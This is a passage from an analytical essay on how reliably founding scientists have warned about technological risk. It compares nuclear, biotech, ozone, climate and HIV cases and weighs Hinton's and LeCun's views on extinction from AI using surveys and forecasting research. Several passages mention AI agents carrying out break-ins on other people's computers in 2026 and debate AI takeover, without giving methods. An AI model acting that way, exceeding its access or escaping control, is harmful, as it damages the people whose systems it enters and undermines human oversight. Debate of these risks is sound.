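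About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved up a whole range, from 40–60% to 60–80%, which sounds more dramatic, but 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. The size of the change depended on how much they had already heard about the argument:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Unchanged | Lowered estimate | Average change |
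|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their views most, which makes sense if the others had already taken the arguments into account. The drop among experts means little because it comes from two people. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and 93% of them agreed with the 2023 statement before Soares spoke. There was no comparison group, and people who have just heard a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous survey. Soares also helped measure the effect of his own talk. The survey is reasonable evidence that an hour of argument can change the views of interested newcomers, but it provides little evidence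 about the general public.

Random assignment deals with several of these problems. In an American experiment from May 2024, about 3,000 people read a short definition of AI. Some then read a mock news article about its benefits, others read one about its risks, and a control group read nothing more. On a seven-point scale, the risk article lowered people's expectations of AI's effects on areas such as jobs and health care by 0.8 points, twice as much as the benefit article raised them. The risk article also slightly increased support for federal regulation, which the benefit article left unchanged. The researchers removed people who rushed through an article, but the control group had no article to rush through, so the groups may not have remained fully comparable.

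That risk article was mainly about errors, robots and surveillance. An earlier experiment used a single sentence warning, among other things, that AI "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 55% among people who saw it, compared with 58% among those who saw no message. Longer texts seem to have a larger effect. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 people several pages of articles about catastrophic risk. Afterwards the readers thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. The study was inconclusive about whether their views on humans losing control of AI changed, although this was close to the articles' main subject. Like the Harvard survey, this part of the study had no separate comparison group. In the randomised part, participants read neutral articles, and describing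 AI as if it were a person made almost no difference.

Mitchell had objected that Hinton's warnings would distract people from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people, according to Neuroscience News. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms such as bias, which worried them more throughout. Mitchell could still be right about governments, because officials' time is more limited than the public's capacity for worry.

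These experiments mostly measured opinion within minutes of participants reading a warning. They show that a warning can change what people say, but not whether the change lasts through a week of other news.

### Does it matter who gives the warning?

Very little research addresses this, and apparently no experiment has given people the same extinction warning attributed to a famous founder, an unknown researcher or no one. The closest test is about energy use. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a message that AI helps the environment, a message that AI harms the environment, or no message. Half of the messages came from a scientist and half from a news outlet.

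The economists measured beliefs about AI's effect on the environment on a scale from −100 to 100. The positive message raised them by 20.4 points when it came from a scientist and 20.7 when it came from the news. The negative message lowered them by 28.4 points when it came from a scientist and 30.4 when it came from the news. The source affected only one of the outcomes they measured: how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge.

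This is good evidence that the content of a message matters more than whether a scientist or a journalist delivers it. It is much weaker evidence about founding researchers, because the scientist was not famous and the news version reported scientists' findings, so both versions relied on the authority of science. Vernon Smith's name had a large effect on reviewers of an economics paper, but reviewers know who the leading people in their field are, whereas most newspaper readers had probably never heard of Hinton before 2023.

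Comparisons of real news items are also inconclusive. In one set of tests, a CNN video about AI risk that featured the physicist Stephen Hawking was especially persuasive, while a CNBC article mostly about Hawking was not. But most of the video was an interview with a documentary filmmaker, whose skill as a speaker may explain why it was persuasive.

A founder's standing may matter more earlier, when journalists decide which dangers to report. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) summarises Neri and Cozman's 2019 argument that experts' public statements draw attention to certain AI risks, and that existential risk in particular became prominent more because of what experts said than because of actual incidents. That argument was plausible in 2019 but has been less true since the break-ins of 2026.

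Their argument is about which risks people hear of. It doesn't imply that people copy experts' opinions, and other evidence suggests that they don't. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, found that 400 American voters rated AI's risks as both more likely and more damaging than 120 AI researchers did. Only those 120 of the 8,000 researchers invited took part, so the comparison is rough. Still, if voters got their views from experts, they were more likely following the alarmed ones in the news than the typical researcher.

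### Trust in AI scientists

Americans think less of AI scientists than of climate scientists or scientists in general, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, which summarises a 2025 study led by Dror Walter. Walter's team surveyed a randomly recruited national panel about five qualities: credibility, prudence, lack of bias, willingness to correct mistakes, and benefit to people. The difference came from doubts about prudence, specifically the belief that AI science was causing unintended consequences. Opinions did not improve significantly between 2024 and 2025, even as more people came across AI in everyday life.

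The finding could help or hurt a founder who warns about AI's risks. People who think AI scientists are reckless may readily believe one who admits it, or they may distrust them all. The study did not test this. The evidence on company leaders is clearer, with 74% of Americans in the Quinnipiac University Poll having little or no trust in them. A founder who has left the industry may be more believable than one who runs a company, though this is also a guess.

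*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* found that political ideology predicted opinions of climate science, and of science in general, much better than it predicted opinions of AI science. Walter said that AI had not been politicised in the United States, "at least not yet". The gap that YouGov found between liberals and conservatives suggests this may be changing, although worrying about AI is different from distrusting the people who build it.

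### Telling people how many scientists agree

Climate researchers have studied a different way of using scientists' authority, by telling people how many scientists agree. Surveys of the scientific literature find that at least 97% of climate scientists accept that humans are warming the planet, but most people underestimate that share. The theory behind this approach, the "gateway belief" model, is that correcting the underestimate makes people more likely to accept climate change themselves, then to worry about it, and then to support action.

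The largest international test, *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), involved 10,527 people. Beforehand, they underestimated the consensus by 12 percentage points on average. Reading that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening raised their estimates by 0.47 standard deviations, a moderate effect. It raised their own belief in climate change by at most 0.10 standard deviations and their worry by about 0.05, and had no direct effect on support for public action. Adding that 88% of climate experts call the problem a crisis made no further difference. Two earlier reviews that pooled many experiments, mostly American, found similar effects of 0.56 on estimates of the consensus and about 0.1 on people's own attitudes.

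The result is therefore well replicated, but the effect gets smaller as the outcomes measured get closer to politics. The message worked better on people with less trust in climate scientists and on those on the political right, mainly because their initial beliefs were less accurate. The participants were volunteers, and 68% had university degrees, so the exact figures may not hold for whole populations.

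Dan Kahan of Yale, the best-known critic, argued that the laboratory results must not carry over to real life, because campaigners had publicised the consensus for years while American opinion barely moved. Defenders answered that belief in human-caused warming has risen since about 2010. Neither trend settles the argument, because many other things influenced opinion over the same years.

Hinton and LeCun disagree too much about the risk of extinction from AI for anyone to honestly claim a 97% consensus on it. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* comes closest to testing such a claim, but its messages were about beneficial uses. In two experiments, people who saw the messages thought more scientists agreed, and this belief was associated with more hope and more support for AI research. That indirect link is weaker evidence than a direct effect,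 because the researchers randomly assigned the messages but not how hopeful people felt.

A 2020 review by Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that telling people about disagreement among scientists tended to have negative effects, such as making the science seem less credible. Reporting a technical uncertainty, such as an error range, mostly did no harm. A founder who gives a range of probabilities may therefore lose less trust than two founders who contradict each other.

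In experiments published in 2016, the psychologist Derek Koehler told people how many economists on a panel agreed or disagreed with various claims. Participants who also read a comment from one economist on each side were worse at telling the claims that nearly all the economists accepted from the ones that divided them than participants who saw only the counts.

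## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Founders have seldom given the public a single view of the risks. In nine of the 11 episodes below, eminent scientists disagreed, sometimes in secret. The policy column lists what happened next, whether or not the founders caused it.

| Episode | What founders said | Did they agree? | What speakers stood to lose | Visible event | Policy that followed | Did the claim hold up? |
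|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's letter, 1939 | A bomb is possible and Germany may want one | Partly | Little | Fission discovered, war in Europe | Uranium Committee, $6,000 | Yes on the bomb; Germany never came close |
| Franck Report, 1945 | A surprise attack will start an arms race | No | Prosecution if they went public | None in public | None | Yes on the arms race, less so on Japan |
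| Hydrogen bomb, 1949 | Oppenheimer's committee: don't build it. Teller: the Soviets will | No | Influence; Oppenheimer lost his clearance | Soviet atomic test | Programme to build it | Teller right about the Soviets, committee about the timescale |
| Fallout, 1957–63 | Pauling: many will die. Teller: the risk is tiny | No | Teller, his weapons tests | Castle Bravo | Ban on all but underground tests | Each partly right |
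| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Hazards are possible and unmeasured | Mostly | Their own experiments | None | Moratorium, then NIH guidelines | Yes as a claim of possibility; no outbreak |
| CFCs, 1973–87 | Molina and Rowland: they destroy ozone. Lovelock: no hazard | No | Little | Antarctic ozone loss, from 1985 | Spray-can limits, Montreal Protocol | Alarm right, and too mild |
| Warming, 1988–92 | Hansen: it has begun. Seitz and Jastrow: mostly the sun | No | Hansen, his funding | Drought and heat | Treaty without binding limits | Hansen right |
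| Nanotechnology, 1986–2004 | Drexler: replicators could run wild. Smalley: assemblers are impossible | No | Smalley, research money | None | Funding for other work, some study of risks | Untested |
| HIV, 1987–2008 | Duesberg: the virus is harmless | No, he was nearly alone | Career | Rising deaths | Delayed treatment in South Africa | No |
| AI, 2023–25 | Hinton and Bengio: it could cause extinction. LeCun: exaggerated | No | LeCun's employer, freedom to release models | ChatGPT | Summit, one bill vetoed, a weaker one signed | Unsettled |
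| AI, 2026 | Hinton: about a year left to act. LeCun: fears of extinction are wrong | No | LeCun, interest in his rival designs | Break-ins by AI agents | No federal law by December | Unsettled |

### Why officials listened, or didn't

Eminence gets founders a hearing, but it doesn't ensure that their advice is followed. Einstein's signature got attention that Szilard's would not have. In 1949 the government asked Oppenheimer, Fermi and Rabi for advice, yet Truman overruled their committee within minutes. Teller and Lawrence, who opposed the committee, were also eminent, so the standing of the two sides may have cancelled out. That wouldn't explain why Coxon, an unknown researcher, drew more attention in 2026 than Hinton did.

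Agreement among founders is harder to test as an explanation because founders so rarely agree. The molecular biologists of 1974 mostly agreed and got their moratorium. The clearest evidence against this explanation is the Durban Declaration, which had 5,000 signatures but, as far as anyone can tell, made no difference to Mbeki. California also passed SB 53 a year after its best-known AI researchers publicly split over SB 1047.

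A request does better when it is specific and asks little of whoever has to agree to it. The 1974 letter named two kinds of experiment, and Szilard asked for a few thousand dollars. SB 53 passed once Wiener had dropped the liability that companies feared. Nevirapine seems like an exception, because South Africa's government restricted it even though it was free. But supplying it widely would have meant backing down in a dispute that Mbeki saw as being about race and colonialism.

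Visible events helped with fallout, ozone and climate, but the biologists got their moratorium without an accident, and international control of the bomb failed even though Hiroshima had shown the danger as plainly as any event has. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them argues that between 1944 and 1951 the shock of the bomb let governments seriously discuss proposals that would normally have looked naive. The best known was the Baruch Plan, a United States proposal to the United Nations that would have given an international body control of nuclear raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. According to another of the 43, the Soviet Union rejected it because it looked like a way to lock in American dominance.

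The last explanation is that a politician was already looking for support, as Mbeki, Sununu and Sanders were. President Gerald Ford may be another example. In March 1976, after an outbreak of swine flu at an army base, he announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. Beside him stood Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the pioneers of polio vaccination, whose presence lent the announcement authority, as History News Network's *The First Swine Flu Epidemic* points out. The experts Ford consulted had backed the plan unanimously. But many of them felt that the meeting was a formality and that he had already decided, according to Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a review for the European Environment Agency. (Steffen Foss Hansen is not the climate scientist.)

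This explanation can't cover every case, because no politician was looking for a halt to gene splicing in 1974. It is also easy to abuse, because anyone can say after a decision that the politician had wanted it all along. The claim needs earlier evidence, such as Mbeki's support for Virodene in 1997 or Sanders's announcement of his bill five days before Coxon resigned.

Two of these explanations together fit the cases best. Founders tended to get their way when few people had to agree and those people had to give up little, or when an official with the power to act already wanted the same thing. Loke, in *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, found a similar pattern in six cases where scientists or companies tried to restrain their own technology. Efforts in small fields did better. In the market for made-to-order DNA, for example, four companies had 80% of the business,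 which made it easier to agree on screening orders. Loke found that no single factor was decisive and that the most successful efforts had nearly all the factors that helped.

This is weak evidence, though, because five yes-or-no explanations can combine in 32 ways and there are only 11 episodes. Researchers also disagree about which efforts succeeded. Loke counts Szilard's campaign for secrecy as one of the two most successful, because Fermi reluctantly held back a measurement on carbon and the National Academy of Sciences later organised a system for withholding sensitive papers. Hatz reports that Katja Grace, who studied the same campaign, judged its success limited or ambiguous at best.

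### Mechanism, size and timing

Founders did best at predicting how the harm would come about. Szilard was right about the chain reaction, and Molina and Rowland were right about chlorine. But first-hand knowledge didn't guarantee a correct view, since Duesberg was an expert on retroviruses and was wrong about one. Seitz and Jastrow were wrong about warming, which neither was known for studying.

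Some of the researchers' estimates were too high and others too low. The actual critical mass of uranium-235 is nearly 80 times what Frisch and Peierls estimated. Molina and Rowland underestimated the damage to the ozone layer, while Hansen's middle scenario projected about 50% more warming than occurred.

Timing depends on how hard governments and companies try, which founders have no special way of knowing. Physicists did fairly well when they could assume a determined, well-funded programme. The Franck Report was about right on when the first Soviet bomb would arrive, while the MAUD Committee expected a bomb in about two years, but it took four. Where no such programme existed, founders were much further off, as Rutherford was about atomic power. Nobody has built the assemblers Drexler described 40 years ago. The Academy's 1983 climate committee made a sensible forecast of the warming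 but was too confident that there would be time to respond.

How much speakers sacrifice for an opinion is a poor guide to whether it is right. Duesberg was wrong, though he gave up more for his opinion than almost anyone else in these cases.

Many alarms are only claims that a disaster is possible, which makes them hard to score. For example, the safe record of recombinant DNA didn't refute the 1974 letter, although Grace notes that people who had put the risk lower still made better predictions. A single outcome is also little evidence of who forecasts better. A common scoring rule squares the gap between the forecast and the result, so lower scores are better. If no disaster happens, a forecast of 10% scores 0.01 and a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001. If one does happen, they score 0.81 and 0.98. The scores are fairly close either way, so it would take many similar forecasts to show which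 forecaster is more accurate.

### What each kind of mistake costs

A precaution is worth taking, on average, if *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *C*. Here *p* is the probability that the danger is real, *r* is the share of the harm the precaution would prevent, *L* is the size of the harm, and *C* is the cost of the precaution. When *L* is far larger than *C*, the precaution can be worth taking even if the danger is probably not real.

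The swine flu programme is a useful example because the epidemic never came. Public agencies spent roughly $125 million on it, and lawsuits over side effects probably cost another $100 million. The flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of a similar loss, the programme would have broken even if the probability of such a pandemic was about 12%. This estimate ignores inflation and deaths from both flu and vaccine side effects. The 1968 pandemic had killed about 33,000 Americans. When officials suspended the programme in mid-December 1976, they had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was several times more common among vaccinated people than among unvaccinated people.

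Ford's decision was a mistake in hindsight but defensible at the time, as Hansen and Tickner also conclude. The process was weaker, because the official committee barely discussed one adviser's suggestion to make the vaccine and store it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic.

In these cases, mistakenly dismissing a risk seems to have done much more harm than caution did. In South Africa, where officials acted on a dismissal of risk, estimates put preventable deaths in the hundreds of thousands, although nobody can say how many to attribute to Duesberg. Caution over recombinant DNA delayed some laboratories by a few years, but it also led researchers from other fields, who had never handled microbes, to learn basic safety. According to Grace, Paul Berg later considered this one of Asilomar's most important results.

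The exception is an alarm that leads people to build something dangerous before a rival does, which can do far more harm than an alarm that leads them to stop. The fear of a German atomic bomb was reasonable but mistaken, and the weapons built in response killed well over 100,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

Precautions can also be too weak to matter. Grace imagines that dangerous organisms escape from laboratories about once a month and that safety rules halve the rate. The rules prevent half the harm if the germ causes a brief stomach ache, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, they delay its destruction by about a month.

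### The review of 88 alleged false alarms

Critics of precaution say it leads governments to regulate dangers that don't exist. When the European Environment Agency was preparing a 2001 collection of ignored warnings, its editors asked industry for examples of needless precaution and got none they considered suitable. Hansen and Tickner later searched the literature systematically for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts, and compiled 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Most came from a few books by critics of regulation.

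To count as a real false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions. A government must have acted against the suspected risk, and later science must have shown with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk was absent. For the science, the reviewers relied first on international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then on national agencies, then on journal articles. Their list of cases breaks down like this:

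| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No government regulated it | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Hair dyes |
| Reducing the risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu, 1976 |

The other three false alarms were warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, American restrictions on irradiating food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned. Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms is misplaced. They also suggested that officials can correct over-regulation quickly. That fits swine flu but not food irradiation, for which regulators gave no new approvals from the late 1960s until the early 1980s.

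*Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), an earlier version of the study, drew a sharp reply in the same journal. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected that the researchers had called risks real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, Cox said they had treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as measurements and ambiguous statistical associations as proof of cause. Cox argued that such loose criteria could explain why they found so few false alarms. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but they stand by the overall result.

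Even if every verdict is correct, 4 in 88 is not the rate at which warnings turn out to be false, because the 88 are cases that critics called false alarms, not a sample of all warnings. The definition of a false alarm also excludes false warnings that governments ignored, such as the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism. That makes sense for studying regulation, but not for judging the people who give warnings. Finally, the 32 unsettled cases are not counted as false alarms. If all of them proved harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 36.

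The review is more convincing as a check on the critics, whose lists of false alarms included acid rain, the ozone layer and global warming.

The sociologist Allan Mazur started from a better list, taken from a 1977 book by Edward Lawless. It covered public controversies over technology between 1948 and 1971, so Lawless could not know how all of them would end. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book, reports that 18 of the 31 warnings proved valid. How much publicity a warning received was unrelated to whether it was true. Warnings that began as ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. Molina and Rowland's paper on CFCs was research of this kind. Mazur's result gives less direct support to open letters and television interviews, even those from a founder, because they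 are not ordinary research.

### Forgotten warnings and prevented harms

People remember the 11 episodes because something dramatic happened or because the speakers were famous, and this distorts any comparison. Research on regulation shows how large the distortion can be. The political scientist David Vogel used prominent cases to argue that the United States had been more cautious than Europe before 1990 and less cautious afterwards. In *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013) replied with a study of 100 risks picked at random from a list of 2,878, according to Fabry and Garbasso (2014). For about a third of the risks, the United States and Europe had been equally cautious throughout. Only 5% showed the full reversal that Vogel described. Wiener and colleagues were defending their own book, but a random sample is a better test of Vogel's claim than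 a handful of well-known examples.

Nobody seems to have made a similar list of founders' statements about risk. It would have to include ignored warnings about harms that never happened, and reassurances that were correct and so never made the news. AI Impacts, a research group that looks for past efforts to prevent distant dangers, faces a related problem. Finding few successes could mean that most attempts failed or that hardly anyone tried.

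Hatz argues that historical analogies can be useful without close similarity, because they can supply concepts, show what is unlikely to work and make ambitious proposals thinkable. That is a good defence of using the Baruch Plan to think about treaties, but it doesn't make famous cases a sound basis for estimating how often founders are right.

A warning can also prevent the harm it predicts and so appear wrong, whereas acting on a mistaken dismissal, as Mbeki did, makes the mistake obvious. Simply counting which predictions came true therefore treats warnings that worked as errors.

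Sometimes there is enough evidence to tell a danger that people averted from one that was never large. Scientists had measured the damage from CFCs before the phase-out took effect, so the case for alarm doesn't depend on guessing what would have happened. With recombinant DNA, NIH began to relax its rules at the end of 1978, and no outbreak followed. Even under the strict rules, containment was poorer than it looked, because the weakened bacteria that researchers relied on were, as Grace notes, hardier than people believed at the time. The lack of outbreaks is therefore better evidence that the danger was small than that the precautions worked.

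## How to weigh a senior AI researcher's risk assessment

Hinton thinks AI might wipe out humanity, LeCun thinks it won't, and most people can't check either man's reasoning. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, called this the "novice/2-expert problem". He asked whether laypeople can have good reason to trust one of two rival specialists more than the other without becoming specialists themselves. He listed five kinds of evidence that might help them:

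1. The arguments the two experts give
2. How many other experts agree with each
3. Their credentials, and what other experts think of their competence
4. Their interests and biases
5. Their track records

Goldman thought track records might be the most useful of these, though people can seldom get hold of them.

### Judging an argument from outside

Much of an expert's argument consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which only specialists can check. Laypeople can still notice when one expert keeps answering the other's objections but the other doesn't respond in turn. Goldman treats this as an indirect sign of greater expertise, but warns that a quick, smooth speaker may simply be a practised debater.

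LeCun's recent arguments are a good example to weigh. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he called an AI takeover science fiction, according to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). He said developers can fine-tune language models (train them further) to avoid giving dangerous answers. That does little to address the summer's break-ins, where the danger came from what agents did on other people's computers, not from what they told users.

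His better argument is that AI improves gradually in many fields, so an all-powerful system won't appear suddenly. Alarmed researchers reply that progress could speed up sharply once AI automates AI research. But *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026, concedes that the size of the speedup is hard to predict.

### Does building AI teach people to forecast its dangers?

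In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein published a joint paper on when to trust an expert's intuition. They started from opposite positions, since Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgement and Klein had studied firefighters who sensed danger correctly without knowing how. They agreed that the environment must be regular enough for present signs to predict what comes next, and that the expert must have had long practice in it with quick, clear feedback. They also agreed that experts' confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right.

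AI researchers can develop good judgment about some predictions because they get regular feedback on them. When they change how a model trains, they find out within hours or weeks whether it improved, and after hundreds of attempts they may have a good feel for what the next model will be able to do. Nobody has had any feedback on predictions of extinction, and there has been little on how governments handle very capable AI. Kahneman and Klein noted that professionals are often skilled at some parts of their job and not at others, without knowing which are which. Hinton therefore deserves more trust on what a neural network can learn than on how long Congress has left to act.

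The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested expert forecasting by collecting roughly 28,000 predictions about politics and economics from 284 experts over about two decades. Specialists did hardly better on their own subject than well-read outsiders, and simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, beat most of them. The experts whom journalists consulted most were, if anything, less accurate. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many ideas and often changed their minds. In later tournaments, Tetlock and his colleagues identified "superforecasters", a small group who stayed unusually accurate from year to year.

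Tetlock's questions were not about technology, so his results apply only loosely here. But they suggest caution about founders in particular. Hinton and LeCun became famous by sticking with neural networks for decades while most of their colleagues thought the idea had failed. They were right, but such persistence may not help with forecasting in general.

MacKenzie's certainty trough describes how sure people are, not whether they are right. He found it while studying the guidance systems of nuclear missiles. The engineers who built and tested these systems knew how many assumptions lay behind the accuracy figures. Officials who were committed to the missiles but had not produced the figures trusted them most. People further away, such as supporters of bombers, were more doubtful. A graph of uncertainty against distance from the work starts high, dips and then rises again.

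If AI follows the same pattern, company executives and investors should sound surer than researchers, whether they predict wonders or disasters. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) think their survey of researchers supports this in *What are AI researchers worried about?*. The evidence is thin because they compared researchers with the British public and had no separate group of committed users. They also found that researchers disagree with one another, but this doesn't prove that each researcher is unsure.

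Professional habits can also keep researchers quiet. An academic who attended a 2017 meeting at Asilomar recalls in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that university researchers there avoided speculating about the future because earlier overpromising had damaged the field's reputation. Their silence was therefore weak evidence that they saw no danger. The same writer now finds it very hard to name a concrete task that AI researchers are sure AI won't be able to do soon.

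### What Hinton and LeCun got right and wrong

Laypeople can check a specialist's prediction by waiting to see whether it comes true. In Goldman's example, only an astronomer could predict today that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. Laypeople can now check some of Hinton's and LeCun's older predictions this way.

In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. Both deadlines have passed. AI programs came to match or beat radiologists at reading some kinds of scan, but hospitals kept training and hiring radiologists, partly because the job also includes advising other doctors and carrying out procedures. In 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly,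 had meant only the reading of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That is a fair description of the technology, but hospitals that had followed his advice would now be short of radiologists.

LeCun's best-known mistake was to underestimate what language models could learn. In a January 2022 interview, he said that a model trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, because no text explains it. He said that even a "GPT-5000" would fail. A little over a year later, GPT-4 could answer such questions.

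In 2023 he gave a more general argument that language models were doomed. If each word has a probability *e* of being a mistake the model can't recover from, an answer of *n* words is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, a 500-word answer would be correct less than 1% of the time. The formula is correct if mistakes are independent and permanent, but newer models can often notice and fix their own mistakes.

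LeCun has also been right about important things. In 2016 he predicted that machines would do most of their learning from raw data without human labels, which is roughly how pre-training works. His claim that language models alone won't reach human-level intelligence is still open. But in Seoul he said current AI only reproduces existing human knowledge "except" in mathematics and software development. This is a large exception, because improving AI is mostly mathematics and software.

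Hinton therefore overestimated how fast an institution would change, while LeCun underestimated what a model could learn. LeCun's error seems more relevant to the danger, since his reassurance depends partly on what AI can't do. Still, critics picked these examples because they were memorable, and a handful of predictions can't establish either man's general accuracy.

### Interests and changes of mind

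A financial interest matters because it may lead someone to make a claim whether or not the claim is true. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The companies may have picked better drugs to study, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

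LeCun was raising $1 billion for his own company when he warned that rival AI laboratories faced a "big bubble explosion" unless they raised prices, according to *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026). In October, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reported that he had "zero concerns" about extinction, a view that would also suit anyone selling AI. But he held both views before he had a company to fund, so his financial interest is a better reason to discount how strongly he states them than to ignore them.

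Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who considers superintelligence a science-fiction idea, applied the same suspicion to people who warn about AI risk. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with Cerf (2026), he said that young people who resign from AI companies know they will get attention and already have their stock options. This is only partly true of Coxon, who kept his OpenAI shares but left Anthropic before his shares there vested. Jordan works at a French public research institute, so a stake in one of the big AI companies doesn't easily explain his opinion.

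The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* describes videos in which current and former researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind respond to the charge that warnings about AI risk are marketing. They recorded the videos for Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit. The researchers' assurances of sincerity prove little, since a marketer would give the same ones. Their criticism of the industry is better evidence that they are sincere. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who still works at OpenAI, said the leading laboratories were racing each other "kind of blindfolded", which an employer wouldn't want in an advertisement. But Palisade was collecting warnings, so the videos can't show how many of the researchers' colleagues disagree.

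The same story reports that Anthropic planned to caution investors about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This warning is less of a statement against interest than it appears, because companies selling shares have to disclose serious risks, and doing so helps protect them from lawsuits.

A change of mind can be stronger evidence than a long-held opinion if something new caused it. Hinton used to think that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. In 2023 he said he had come to think that digital networks learn better than brains in one respect. Thousands of copies can learn different things and then share them by exchanging connection strengths, while people have to pass on knowledge slowly through language. Other specialists can examine that reason. By contrast, no discovery justified Nierenberg's shift in 1989 from attributing warming to greenhouse gases to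 attributing it to the sun. Hinton also changed his mind after ChatGPT had impressed almost everyone, so anyone who has already taken ChatGPT into account should give his change of mind less weight.

### What other AI researchers think

Founders' estimates of the risk vary widely, partly because they are estimates of different things. Bengio gave a 20% probability in 2023 that AI "turns out catastrophic", and Amodei gave 10% to 25% for something going badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization", according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Neither description necessarily means extinction. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two less famous researchers' estimates of the probability of extinction. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50% with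 no date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly at 70% within three years if nobody regulates or slows AI.

Hinton usually puts the risk at 10% to 20% in public, but *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists him at 50%. He has explained that his own impression is above 50% and that he lowers it because colleagues he respects are less worried. Averaging his public figure with those colleagues' estimates would therefore count their opinions twice.

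Surveys show how the founders' views compare with those of other researchers. Grace's group, AI Impacts, ran the best-known one in 2023, writing to about 20,000 published AI researchers and hearing from 2,778. Kestin and Soares report that 1,321 of them gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because some gave much higher figures. Hinton and Bengio are therefore more worried than the typical researcher, and LeCun is less worried.

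Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, refused to take part in the survey. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some asked people to assume that machines would eventually outperform humans at everything. The wording behind the headline 5% figure contains no such assumption, so that complaint doesn't apply to it. His other objection, that most respondents had probably not carried out a careful risk analysis, is harder to answer.

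Grace defends the survey in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", many participants received $50, and those who had given the subject little or no thought had the same 5% median as everyone else. These facts are good evidence that the result didn't come from worried people volunteering in large numbers. But the matching medians also support Dietterich, because if people who have barely considered a question give the same answer as everyone else, the answer may be little more than a convenient small number. Grace agrees that the forecasts are rough. She thinks they are mainly useful for disproving the idea that nobody who works on AI is worried.

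In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than asking for probabilities. Of the 4,260 people in their final sample, 3,718 answered. Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk, and 4.0% mentioned keeping AI aligned with human values or under control. No single worry dominated, and the most common, malicious use, reached only 10.6%. The low figure for existential risk doesn't contradict AI Impacts' results, because someone who puts the probability of extinction at 5% can reasonably worry more about disinformation, which is already happening.

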